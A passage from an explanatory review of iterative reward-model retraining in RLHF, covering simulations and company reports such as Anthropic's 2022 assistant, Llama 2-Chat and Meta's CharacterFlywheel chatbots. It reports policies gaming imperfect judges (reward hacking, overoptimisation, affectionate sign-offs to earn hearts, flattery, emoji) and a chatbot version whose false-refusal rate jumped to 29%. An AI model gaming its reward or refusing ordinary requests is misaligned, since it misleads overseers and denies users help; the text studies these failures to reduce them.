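Wolf and colleagues designed their simulation to answer that question. They ran the loop for four rounds, and the gold model labelled 1,000 new pairs in each. They repeated most set-ups with eight random seeds. The basic judges had 70 million parameters, but they also tested larger ones with 160 million. Every 300 steps of policy training, they collected answers to 2,000 unseen instructions and scored them with both the judge and the gold model. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), which allowed the policies to move more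 than 200 nats from the starting model.

In round one, the gold score fell below zero once the policy reached a KL distance of about 200 nats. By round four, policies that had restarted from the original model still had positive gold scores at that distance. The gap between the judge's average score and the gold average narrowed from round to round, and policies reached higher gold scores for the same KL distance. In most set-ups, the gains shrank after the third round. Every set-up still had a small amount of overoptimisation after the fourth.

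The source of the pairs used to train the judge must matter as well as their number, although the comparison that shows this rests on only four seeds. Wolf and colleagues trained some judges on the newest 1,000 pairs alone. These judges had no more data in round four than in round one, and they still prevented the collapse. More data may also help later judges when they are trained on all the pairs so far, since they have 4,000 by round four and Gao and colleagues had already found that more labels reduce overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues did not train a judge on 4,000 pairs from the original policy, which would have shown how much of the gain from four rounds a developer could get from one large round.

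### What to carry over from one round to the next

Wolf and colleagues varied three parts of the loop.

| Carried over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | Newest only; all so far; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling all pairs gave the highest gold scores |
| Judges | Newest only; average of all scores; lowest score from any judge; average of the judges' parameters | Little difference with 70-million-parameter judges; larger judges gained more from combination |
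| Policy | Restart from the original; continue from the latest; start in between | Restarting was the most reliable |

Pooling had its clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats, but training the judge takes more compute every round. Keeping the dataset at a fixed size by sampling from all rounds did only slightly better than using the newest pairs, and including each prompt exactly once in the sample helped little. So no method that takes less compute seems to replace keeping the whole archive, at least with judges this small. This fits the simulation in which Gauthier and colleagues rescued a small judge by training it on every answer it had received.

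Combining old judges is another way to retain what was learned in earlier rounds. With 70-million-parameter judges, averaging their scores was not significantly better than using the newest judge alone. This may be because early judges weren't trained on the kind of answers later policies write, so their scores add error. With 160-million-parameter judges, however, using either the average or the lowest score came close to the results of pooling by round four. When the lowest score is used, an answer needs a high score from every judge, so a policy can't succeed by exploiting a flaw in just one of them. The developer has to run all the judges during policy training, which offsets some of the savings from smaller datasets.

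A poor choice of starting policy did the most damage. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round two, and their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Under the same data-sampling scheme, policies that restarted from the original model improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that long training had made the policy's answers less varied. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy still produces, so a better judge helps little once the policy has stopped producing good ones. Less varied answers probably also make poorer training data for the judge, which learns very little from comparing two nearly identical answers.

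Retraining may correct the judge and still leave a bad policy, so a developer has to check both. Wolf and colleagues tested the continuing policies with sampled data, so pooled data might still have rescued them.

The intermediate option mixes parameters. The new starting policy is

(1 − η) × previous starting policy + η × previous trained policy

where η is between 0 and 1, and η = 1 means continuing from the latest policy. On average, these policies improved steadily over the four rounds, and they improved more with the larger judge. But the average hides some bad runs: where a policy had overoptimised severely, mixing did not bring it back. Restarting avoids this risk by discarding the old policy altogether. The price is that every round has to cover the same ground again, which limits how far the policy can get.

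### A mismatch that average scores hide

A judge's average score can match the gold average even if the judge badly overrates a few answers, and those are the answers that further training will make more common. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions of scores. They first rescaled the scores from each model to have mean zero and variance one, because shifting or stretching a reward doesn't change which policies it favours. Then they computed the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a standard measure of the difference between two samples. Its square is

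average similarity within the judge's scores + average similarity within the gold scores − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

where two scores have a similarity near 1 if they are close together and near 0 if they are far apart. When the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel.

Suppose the gold model scores nine answers 1/3 and one terrible answer −3, while the judge scores five answers 1 and the other five −1. Both sets of scores have mean zero and variance one. The MMD between them is still well above zero, because the gold scores include one far lower than any the judge gives.

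In each round, the discrepancy first fell and then rose again at high KL distances, rising fastest in round one. This makes sense because a policy that restarts from the original model moves towards the labelled answers in the judge's training pairs, and then past them. Even in later rounds, when the average scores were close, the discrepancy returned once the policy had moved far enough. Retraining thus lets a developer trust the judge further from the original model, but still only up to a limit.

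The measure has a serious weakness because it ignores *which* answer received which score. If the gold model scores three answers −1, 0 and 1 and the judge scores them 1, 0 and −1, the MMD is zero, even though the judge ranks them in reverse order. Conversely, a judge that ranks every answer correctly but squeezes the top scores together will have a positive MMD. In the final round, judges trained only on the newest pairs had a consistently low discrepancy, but pooling produced better policies. The share of answer pairs that the two models rank differently would have been easier to interpret.

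### What correct labels rule out

The gold model in this simulation both labels the training pairs and grades the final policy. The narrowing gap is good evidence that a retrained judge comes to match the labeller's standard, but not that people would endorse that standard. If the gold model scored long answers too highly, longer answers would count as better, so the experiment can't reveal an error that labeller and judge share. Hardt's echo, in which labels drift towards the current judge's scores, also can't occur because the gold model never changes.

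Ibarz and colleagues provide a partial substitute, because in some of their experiments people supplied the labels while the game still recorded the true score. They told contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout the contractors valued hitting the ball over scoring points. The judge learned this preference, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball on purpose because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. New human labels arrived about every six hours throughout training, but they did not remove these errors because they reflected the same preferences.

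Random mistakes seem to matter less than consistent ones. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, and when Ibarz and colleagues added that much noise to simulated labels, performance hardly fell in most games (Montezuma's Revenge was the exception). However, each game had only one run for each amount of human labelling, and in most games human labels worked about as well as simulated ones. In Pong, more human labels improved play, so a fixed preference can't have been the whole problem there. Still, these runs show how a judge can keep learning from people and end up with the wrong target, a case that a gold reward model excludes.

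### Updating after every batch

Four rounds of 1,000 pairs is a slow schedule. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested faster ones at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy. Their simulated labeller was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Three of their methods differ mainly in when the judge learns:

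- **Offline:** the original policy writes all the answers, and the developers fit one judge and train the policy once.
- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 comparisons, they fit a new judge to all the comparisons so far and retrain the policy from its original parameters.
- **Continuous:** after every 64 comparisons, they make a small update to the current judge and then to the current policy.

The periodic method pools the data and restarts the policy, the combination that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. With 200,000 comparisons, it allows seven complete rounds, while the continuous method allows more than 3,000 small updates.

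Both kinds of updating did much better than the offline method for the same number of labels. Asghari and colleagues add that the advantage of periodic updating grows as the period shrinks, while the cost of repeatedly training new models rises. They plot the periodic and continuous results as curves without stating the size of the gap between them. Their best-known result, that fewer than 20,000 labels can match 200,000 offline labels, belongs to a fourth method. It also updates continuously, but it chooses which answers to compare by looking for pairs on which 100 variants of the judge disagree most. The tenfold saving is therefore the joint effect of frequent updates and better questions. (The paper's projected thousandfold saving extends the fitted curves to a million labels, five times as many as the experiment used.)

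Checkpoint selection also complicates the comparison. For both the offline policy and the periodic method, Asghari and colleagues saved checkpoints during training and kept the one that the simulated labeller rated best on test prompts. This outside check on when to stop protects both methods from the worst of overoptimisation, but with real labellers someone would have to pay for it.

Continuous updating has a problem of its own. After some number of batches, earlier versions of the method suddenly became much worse. A lower learning rate delayed the fall, and going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided it, but both gave up performance. The solution was a small change to policy training. If the judge puts the chance that answer A beats answer B at p, the update for A has the weight

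p − 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small positive number that the paper calls an *affirmative nudge*. Take p = 0.7. Without the nudge, A has a weight of 0.2 and B has −0.2. With ε = 0.05 (an illustrative value), the weights become 0.25 and −0.15, so training strengthens the sampled answers slightly more than it weakens them.

The nudge contains no information about what people prefer, yet it prevented the collapse. This suggests that the collapse came at least partly from how the policy was updated, and not only from the judge's errors. Continuous updating works well with the nudge even though it never restarts the policy. Carrying the policy over, instead of restarting it as advised, may therefore be dangerous mainly when the policy trains for thousands of steps between corrections, as it did in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues.

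### When a fixed judge is enough

New labels are expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid the need for them by refitting the judge to the current policy using only the old labels. A judge that is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, like the straight line in the toy model, needs a new fit when the policy's answers change, so even unlimited labels from the original policy would not help.

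The remedy is to give each old pair a weight equal to

(how many times likelier answer A has become) × (how many times likelier answer B has become)

If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write response A and twice as likely to write response B, the pair counts six times as much. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summarisation with a one-billion-parameter policy and a gold reward model. Standard training won 62.9% of comparisons with reference summaries. Training with two refits of the judge won 73.6%, averaged over three seeds.

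The method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one, which may contribute to this gain. In a separate test with one seed, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the penalty's reference point while keeping the first judge raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement in this test therefore required no change to the judge.

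The weights were also much weaker than the formula suggests. Large weights make the fit unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. With that exponent alone, a pair that had become a million times more likely would count only 1.4% more. Some of the remaining gain could come from replacing the judge, since a refitted judge will have slightly different flaws from the one the policy has been exploiting. Reweighting also can't supply information that the old labels lack. If no labelled pair contains a confident falsehood about drug interactions, for example, reweighting won't teach the judge to mark one down.

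Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did not retrain the judge at all. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model that reads a solution to a mathematics problem and, without seeing the reference answer, outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. They adjusted its probabilities once, using 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, and then froze it. For comparison, they built an ordinary judge with the same underlying model, prompt and adjustment, but took its probabilities directly from the model's next-word predictions.

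Each judge was used to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps, and all 25,600 answers from each run were checked against the answer key. A judge's *calibration error* is the gap between its average probability and the share of answers that were correct, measured in each of ten probability bands and then averaged across bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. The new judge had a calibration error of 0.074 on the policy's changing answers, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. The new judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training.

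| Reward during training | Accuracy on the MATH500 test |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random reward | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, frozen | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge, frozen | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The frozen calibrated judge did as well as the answer key here, so retraining could have added very little. But it is doubtful that calibration was the reason. The ordinary judge was frozen too, and the gap between its scores and the truth did not grow uncontrollably either. Its policy finished only 1.3 points behind, which could easily be noise with one seed. The training method is part of the explanation. It rewards each answer according to how far its score lies above the average for eight answers to the same problem, so if a judge underrates all eight by the same amount, the error cancels out. The method depends instead on the judge ranking right answers above wrong ones, and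 the two judges were closer in that ability. A randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 95.6% of the time with the calibrated judge and 94.3% of the time with the ordinary one.

A better explanation for the success of both frozen judges is that the test was easy. Each judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, whereas the smaller judges used by Wolf and colleagues were about a sixth of the policy's size. The judges also only had to decide whether the final answer was correct, which has a definite answer that does not depend on tone or length. And 100 training steps may have been too few for the policy to reach outputs that the judges would score wrongly. Agnihotri and Kapoor, whose company built the calibrated judge, did not test a retrained judge or any task outside mathematics, so their results don't show whether a fixed judge would stay reliable during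 longer training on open-ended questions.

Their own follow-up experiment shows how easily a fixed judge can lose its calibration. They trained the policy for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that it had mostly failed at the start. The judge still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its average probability was 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. It had been calibrated on answers of which 36% were correct, about twice that share. The policy scored 74.1%, against 75.3% for one trained with the answer key, a difference within the noise.

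The calibration failed because the problems changed, before the policy had moved very far. A developer can detect this only by labelling some of the current policy's answers, so even a fixed judge needs fresh labels to check it. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. That would be a small round of retraining that adjusts two numbers instead of millions.

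## What companies report from repeated training with human labels

Companies that retrain a judge on a working product use human labellers, who get tired, leave and disagree with one another. Company reports are therefore a harder test of the loop than a simulation with a gold reward model. They are also harder to interpret, because companies train new versions for release and tend to change the data, prompts, algorithms and features together. The first two cases below, from 2022 and 2023, are now dated. The third, from March 2026, is the most detailed account of the loop that any company has published.

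### Anthropic's weekly rounds in 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with it, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one. Anthropic trained a judge on these choices.

The helpfulness judge was well calibrated overall on held-out pairs. But when Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both replies scored above some threshold, the judge's accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three reasons, of which more data can fix only the first: the training data contained few very good replies, telling two good replies apart takes more skill, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores, which makes them harder to rank.

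They also measured what happens when a policy trains against such a judge by splitting the comparisons in half, training one judge on each half, and training the policy against the first judge only. The two judges agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first judge's scores rose above the second's. A developer can use such a gap as a warning sign without collecting new labels. But both judges learned from the same labellers and from answers by the same models, and Bai and colleagues warn that the judges may fail in the same way.

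The researchers collected more comparisons of high-scoring replies, where the judge had too few. A policy trained for high scores writes mostly such replies, so they had crowdworkers talk to the newest policy, added the comparisons to the existing pool, and trained a new judge and a new policy from scratch. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons. Because training makes a policy's replies less varied, they deployed several versions at once.

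The final judge picked the reply crowdworkers preferred in 74% of pairs from the original model, 70% of pairs from a model that used an early judge to select its best reply, and 67% of pairs from the weekly policies. Better replies are harder to rank, even for a judge that has trained on them. These figures can't show whether retraining helped, because they don't include an older judge's accuracy on the newest pairs.

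A controlled experiment by Bai and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained one judge on 44,000 comparisons of the original model's replies and another on 44,000 comparisons split equally among all three kinds. They then trained a policy against each judge with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data judge. Since both judges had the same number of comparisons, the source of the comparisons must have mattered.

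It is less certain which aspect of the source mattered. The pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, so the later labels may have been better. The two policies were also trained on different prompts, because each used the prompts from its own set of comparisons.

Even the final judge overestimated how often crowdworkers would prefer its policy to the starting model. Part of the excess came from adding up score gaps. If policy A scores 2 above policy B, and B scores 2 above C, the predicted chance that A beats B is 88%, as is the chance that B beats C. Adding the gaps gives A a 98% chance of beating C, but people's actual preferences may not add up this way. Another part came from comparing the judge and the crowdworkers on different material. During training, the judge scored single replies to old conversations, whereas the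 crowdworkers rated replies in conversations that the tested models had helped to write. When Bai and colleagues applied the judge to the crowdworkers' conversations, a large share of the excess disappeared.

These results measure progress towards what crowdworkers preferred, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs. Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and they often chose replies containing web links that didn't work. The judge's most confident mistakes on a separate test were similar, in that it preferred polished but misleading answers to honest admissions of ignorance. Weekly labels from people who don't check facts would not correct that preference.

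The 22,000 weekly comparisons also included no harmful requests. For those requests, crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful reply, which taught the judge what to avoid but little about what a good response looks like. Another week of asking the same question would not have filled that gap. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The developers partly fixed this behaviour by training the policy on a larger share of ordinary prompts, and they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future.

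### Llama 2-Chat's fourteen batches in 2023

Meta ran a longer version of this loop for Llama 2-Chat. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared answers from two variants of the model and recorded how much better the winner was. They delivered 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 and totaled about 1.4 million. As batches arrived, the developers trained new judges, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and then five successive policies. Before each new policy, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers, because a judge's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it learned from.

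Meta gave this as the reason for the schedule but published no measurement of the fall. The final helpfulness judge matched annotators on 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness pairs. Its accuracy was 80.7% on pairs where the annotator called the winner significantly better and 54.7% on pairs where the annotator was unsure or saw a negligible difference. As the policy improved, annotators put a growing share of pairs in the second group. A judge's accuracy can therefore fall from round to round because the paired responses are closer in quality, even if the judge has not become worse.

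Up to version 3, the developers trained each policy only on the best answers from the version before it, and version 3 became worse at writing rhyming poems. They found that adding the best answers from all earlier versions solved the problem. Wolf and colleagues later got their best results by taking a similar approach with the judge and pooling its data.

As an outside check, Meta compared its judges with a more general reward model trained on public preference data. The two hadn't diverged, and the developers suggested that repeated updates might be the reason, though they had no run without updates for comparison. Meta's judges favoured Llama 2-Chat over ChatGPT by more than GPT-4 or human raters did. GPT-4 gave the latest version over 60% of wins, while human raters gave the largest version 36% wins, 31.5% ties and 32.5% losses. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough.

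### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Llama 3.1, Meta trained seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by March 2025.

The team aimed to increase engagement, which it measured as breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user was active during the test week. Depth is the average amount of activity among active users. Neither can serve directly as a training score, so the team trained a 70-billion-parameter judge on trained annotators' comparisons of how engaging answers were. In each round, the team released a model, sampled conversations from its users and from internal testers, had annotators label answers, retrained the judge on all the accumulated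 data, and trained the next model. It then compared the new version with the current one in a randomised test on live users, normally lasting a week.

Before the launch, annotators also compared each version with its predecessor. They preferred the new one in 50.2% to 52.5% of cases, while the judge preferred it in 53.6% to 57.6%. Nie and colleagues take both results as confirmation of progress because they are above 50%, but the difference between them adds up over several rounds. Annotators preferred version 2 to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 38.5% of the time. Chaining the next five human results through the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that version 7 would be preferred to GPT-4o about 45% of the time, close to the 46.2% that annotators gave it, while chaining the judge's results predicts 71%.

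A judge's win rate can greatly exaggerate a small advantage, even if the judge makes no mistakes. If 52% of annotators preferred the new version's answer in every pair, a judge that always picked the answer most annotators preferred would pick the new version every time. So a 70% win rate doesn't mean that seven in ten users would prefer the new version.

### Old judges on new answers

Nie and colleagues publish the comparison that the Anthropic report lacks. They tested judges from four dates in 2024, each on all four batches of labels. *Static* pairs are answers at the end of an existing conversation. *Interactive* pairs come from annotators who chatted with a character themselves. Each cell in this table gives a judge's accuracy in per cent, first on static pairs and then on interactive pairs.

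| Judge trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

On unseen batches, a judge usually scored 55–60% on static pairs and 50–55% on interactive ones. Guessing would score 50% on both. Training on a new batch made a judge much more accurate on that batch. On the December batch, the December judge scored 74.2% on static pairs and 66.9% on interactive ones, while the November judge scored 61.9% and 54.6%. Retrained judges also kept their accuracy on older batches, which Nie and colleagues credit to changing the annotation guidelines as little as possible.

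The September judge's results make it doubtful that this pattern comes mainly from the policy gradually moving away from what the judge was trained on. The judge's accuracy on static pairs dropped to 57.2% on the October batch but was still 57.5% on the December batch, by which time Meta had released two more versions. If gradual movement were the main cause, accuracy should have kept falling. Accuracy seems to depend mostly on whether the judge has trained on the batch. Each batch had its own mix of prompts, characters, product features and perhaps annotators, and a judge could learn any of these. Testing the old judge on fresh pairs from the old policy would distinguish the two explanations.

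Noisy labels also partly explain the low scores. In a separate experiment, three annotators labelled each pair. When each pair used one randomly chosen annotator's label, a judge that had not trained on this data scored 59.0%, and training raised this to 60.2% at best. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. A judge that scores near 55% may therefore still do reasonably well on clear cases. But noise also lowers a judge's accuracy on its own batch, so it can't explain the drop between batches unless the later labels were much noisier.

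The table is still good evidence that retraining restores the judge's agreement with its annotators, and that an old judge would have predicted their current preferences poorly. It doesn't show whether retraining the judge improved the next policy.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12 came out on 25 November 2024. The judge rated its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, the highest win rate of any version, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. In the live test, breadth rose by 0.05%, which is indistinguishable from zero, and depth fell by 2.9%, with a 95% interval from about −5.6% to −0.2%.

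Nie and colleagues diagnose overoptimisation. They say reinforcement learning had pushed the policy towards answers that the judge scored unreliably, and the policy had overfitted to the user conversations behind the judge's training data. By then the judge had been retrained on many rounds of fresh labels, including a batch dated a week before the release. As in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, repeated retraining did not make it safe to optimise the policy hard against the judge within a single round.

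Meta could have detected the failure of version 12 by comparing two judges or by comparing user traffic with internal traffic, but only the traffic comparison revealed it. The main judge scores each answer separately, while the second judge reads both answers together. Nie and colleagues use both in evaluation to reduce the risk of reward hacking. But the second judge also favored version 12, with a win rate of 66.8% on user traffic. A different design didn't help much when the judges had been trained on the same kind of labels. (The paper describes the traffic comparison in one place as two sets of prompts and in another as judges trained on two kinds of traffic.) These results support the warning by Bai and colleagues about judges that share their errors, and they suggest that a second judge is most useful when its data come from a different source.

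The diagnosis is plausible, but the cause remains uncertain because no experiment separated the possible causes. Nie and colleagues report that version 12 used emoji aggressively. They also cite its failure as a reason not to use models of user reactions, such as thumbs-up, directly in reinforcement learning, which suggests that these models may have contributed.

### Is 65% the right ceiling?

After version 12, the team decided that the judge's win rate for a new version over the old one should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a wide gap between the user and internal figures should count as a warning. Like a KL penalty, a win-rate ceiling limits how much the policy can change in a single round, but it measures the change by how often the judge prefers the new version instead of by how much the policy's text differs.

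Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the rule and that engagement recovered. Their own results are less tidy:

| Version | Win rate, user traffic (%) | Win rate, internal (%) | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2 | 49.7 | −0.4 | +3.5 |
| 9 | 53.6 | 59.4 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
| 10 | 63.7 | 65.8 | +2.1 | +3.8 |
| 11 | 66.5 | 63.7 | +4.5 | +18.2 |
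| 12 | 70.7 | 43.7 | +0.05 | −2.9 |
| 13 | 58.8 | 57.3 | +2.1 | +19.4 |
| 14 | 68.1 | 57.3 | +8.8 | +11.2 |
| 15 | 55.7 | 50.3 | +0.4 | +5.0 |

Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth and a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic, well above the 65% ceiling. Version 11, with the second-largest gain, was also above the ceiling. Except for version 12, breadth rose almost in step with the judge's win rate. Strictly enforced, the 65% limit would have blocked the two versions that gained the most breadth. Elsewhere, the paper gives the limit as 70%, which would have allowed both.

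The gap between the two win rates identifies the failure better. It was 27 points for version 12, and the next largest was 11 points, for version 14. One failure is too few to test either rule properly, but on this record a developer has more reason to worry when two judges or prompt sets disagree than when a score is high alone.

The headline result that seven of the eight released versions raised engagement holds for breadth and depth separately, but breadth fell for version 8 and depth fell for version 12. The table shows that only four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) raised both by more than the margin of error. Meta also introduced image generation in version 9 and let the characters offer images unprompted in version 10. Nie and colleagues credit images with all of version 9's gain in breadth and name them as the main reason for version 10's.

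### Emoji, length and who did the correcting

A judge trained on pairs of answers to recognize which is more engaging can easily learn to favor long answers or ones full of emoji instead. The team tried to prevent this before training by discarding pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emoji. They then tracked a changing list of surface traits, including formatting and stock phrases such as "I feel like". For each trait, they compared chosen answers with rejected ones, because the judge may learn to reward a trait that is much more common in the chosen answers. They also checked the policy's answers after each training stage to see which stage had introduced a change.

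Nie and colleagues report that emoji use rose sharply around versions 11 and 12, and that they reduced it by changing the annotation guidelines and the data mix. The details are hard to confirm because their appendix shows emoji in 16.7% of version 12's answers, a smaller share than in any of the first eight versions, and has no figures for later versions. The reported spike may come from a different set of prompts.

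In a small experiment, the team removed every emoji from the answers before the judge saw them, so the judge could not reward emoji. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The team attributes the rise to the policy imitating the style of the earlier conversations in the training prompts, which contained emoji. Retraining the judge can't correct this kind of error because the judge isn't causing it, so the prompts need to be cleaned instead.

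Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting because bad traits that appeared in one version usually faded within a few more. The false-refusal rate on internal prompts, for instance, jumped from 17.0% to 29.0% in version 5 and was down to 14.6% by version 15. Of the four outcomes, these numbers support correction after an overshoot. But the term "self-correcting" understates the role of people. Annotators answered a specific question about false refusals in every round, and engineers noticed the emoji and rewrote the guidelines.

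The repair of the Hindi answers shows how this worked. Someone noticed in live traffic that the model often replied in English to people writing in Hindi, and the team found that the judge was biased towards English replies to Hindi prompts. They collected extra labelled pairs to correct the judge and added training examples drawn from the failures. On a difficult test set, wrong-language replies fell from 75% to 1.5%. In routine measurements, the share of Hindi conversations with replies in the right language rose from 62% in version 13 to 86% in version 15.

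Instructions to characters are a similar case. If a user specifies that a character is a gruff sailor, for example, an answer in a cheerful customer-service tone is a violation. The rate of violations fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, as scored by an AI judge. Annotators had been tagging violations and rewriting bad answers, which gave the policy direct examples to learn from. The fall was nearly complete before the public launch, so retraining on live traffic can't have caused it. On a broader set of prompts, the rate fell from about 27% to 16% by version 15.

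### Engagement is not endorsement

The loop corrected several problems that Meta's staff could name and measure, but its overall direction came from annotators' sense of what is engaging and from how much people used the product. Higher use may mean that people enjoy a character, that they find it hard to stop, or that the character takes five messages to say what would fit in one. The share of answers with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, which could reflect warmth or flattery. Meta published no measure of whether users are glad, a month later, of the time they spent.

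An earlier project at Meta shows how far user behaviour can diverge from quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to predict whether a user would give a message a heart, which about one message in a thousand receives. Across ten model versions that had not trained against this judge, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in hearts from live users. They then made the judge's score part of the training score. Hearts rose by 9.7% in a live test with a weight of 0.1, and by 28% with a weight of 0.3.

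Users sent more hearts, so the judge had predicted the direction of the change correctly. But helpfulness scores fell further as the heart judge's weight rose, and safety scores fell too. Answers became bubblier. When the weight was too high, the policy ended its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", since people often give a heart when they close a pleasant conversation. Han and colleagues recommend the milder weight and advise against using the heart judge without separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

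New data on users could correct version 12's judge, which mispredicted what users would do, but it would not fix this failure. The heart judge's predictions were right, so retraining it on the new conversations would only confirm that affectionate farewells earn hearts. Nie and colleagues found the same bias in thumbs-up reactions, and compare it to the sycophancy that OpenAI had to remove from ChatGPT. They therefore used predicted reactions only to help select training examples, and used the judge trained on annotators' comparisons for reinforcement learning. This keeps one source of error out of reinforcement learning, but annotators are still asked which answer is more engaging.

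### The missing run

The systems in the Anthropic and Llama reports improved, but that alone doesn't show that retraining the judge was the reason. Over 15 versions, Meta's chatbot also gained more data, image generation and a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. Nobody trained another version 13 against the September judge to measure how much the retraining helped. Researchers still often cite these reports as proof that the loop works. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), for example, describes its effectiveness as "validated in various real-world systems".

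The closest thing to a controlled experiment in *CharacterFlywheel* is a comparison of prompts. The team trained two policies from the same starting model, one on prompts from recent users' conversations and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This experiment varied the policy's prompts, not the judge's training data. The 2022 comparison of equal-sized datasets by Bai and colleagues is still the better test of the judge's data, although it covers only one model and one measure of success.

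Other recent reports don't fill the gap. *Command A* (2025), on a model from the Canadian company Cohere, describes a loop in which the newest models write answers, a judge built on a recent model scores them, and the developers retrain and repeat. People wrote the answers to prompts that the models handled badly, which gave the loop a modest anchor in human data, but the report doesn't give the loop's results by round. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training a policy on its own answers, scored by a ready-made public reward model that stayed fixed, without collecting new human labels. Some developers evidently consider a fixed judge good enough, at least for a single stage of training.

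Meta could have compared an old judge with a retrained one using the tools it already had. To choose between two reinforcement-learning algorithms, the team trained two models from the same starting point on the same data, tested both on live users, and found a 1.5% difference in breadth. The same test with the two judges would have measured the benefit of retraining, at least for engagement.

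## Experiments and reports in which the judge is updated without new human labels

Collecting new human comparisons every round is expensive, so several groups have tried to retrain the judge without them. They then need another way to detect the judge's errors, which can be the policy's own progress, tasks whose answers a program can check, or the effect of the judge's feedback on the policy's next attempt. Checkable answers provide a fixed reference because neither model can change them. Progress is a weaker guide because someone or something first has to decide whether the policy has improved.

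### Treating the newer answer as the better one

If training has improved a policy, its new answers should usually be better than its old ones. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, used this assumption as a source of labels. Their policy and judge both had 8 billion parameters, and they worked with about 60,000 prompts. The method has five steps:

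1. **Sample and score.** The policy writes five answers to each prompt, and the current judge scores them.
2. **Train the policy.** The winner is the shortest answer with an above-average score, and the loser is the answer with the lowest score. The policy learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the winner likelier relative to the loser without a separate reinforcement-learning stage.
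3. **Pick a version.** The current judge compares each saved version of the policy with the policy from before the update. The version with the highest win rate goes forward, but if that rate is below 60%, training stops.
4. **Label.** The old and new policies answer another set of prompts, and the new policy's answer counts as the better one.
5. **Retrain the judge.** The developers discard pairs in which the current judge strongly favours the old answer, by more than one standard deviation of its scores. They train a new judge on the rest, mixed with pairs that the old judge labelled itself.

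These labels can improve the judge even though the old judge decided what the policy learned, because a policy generalises from thousands of pairs. If the judge labels most of those pairs correctly and its mistakes are scattered, the policy can improve even on prompts where the judge would pick the wrong answer. The new labels on those prompts then correct the judge.

An ablation supports this explanation. When Shi and colleagues trained the judge only on pairs that the old judge had labelled, the policy's score on AlpacaEval-2, a test of general instruction following, fell by 6.3 points to about 48%, close to the 47.2% achieved with a judge that never changed. Similarly, in the toy model, refitting a line to its own scores reproduced the same line.

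In the main experiment, the policy was updated twice, with the judge retrained in between. The comparison policy was updated three times against the original judge.

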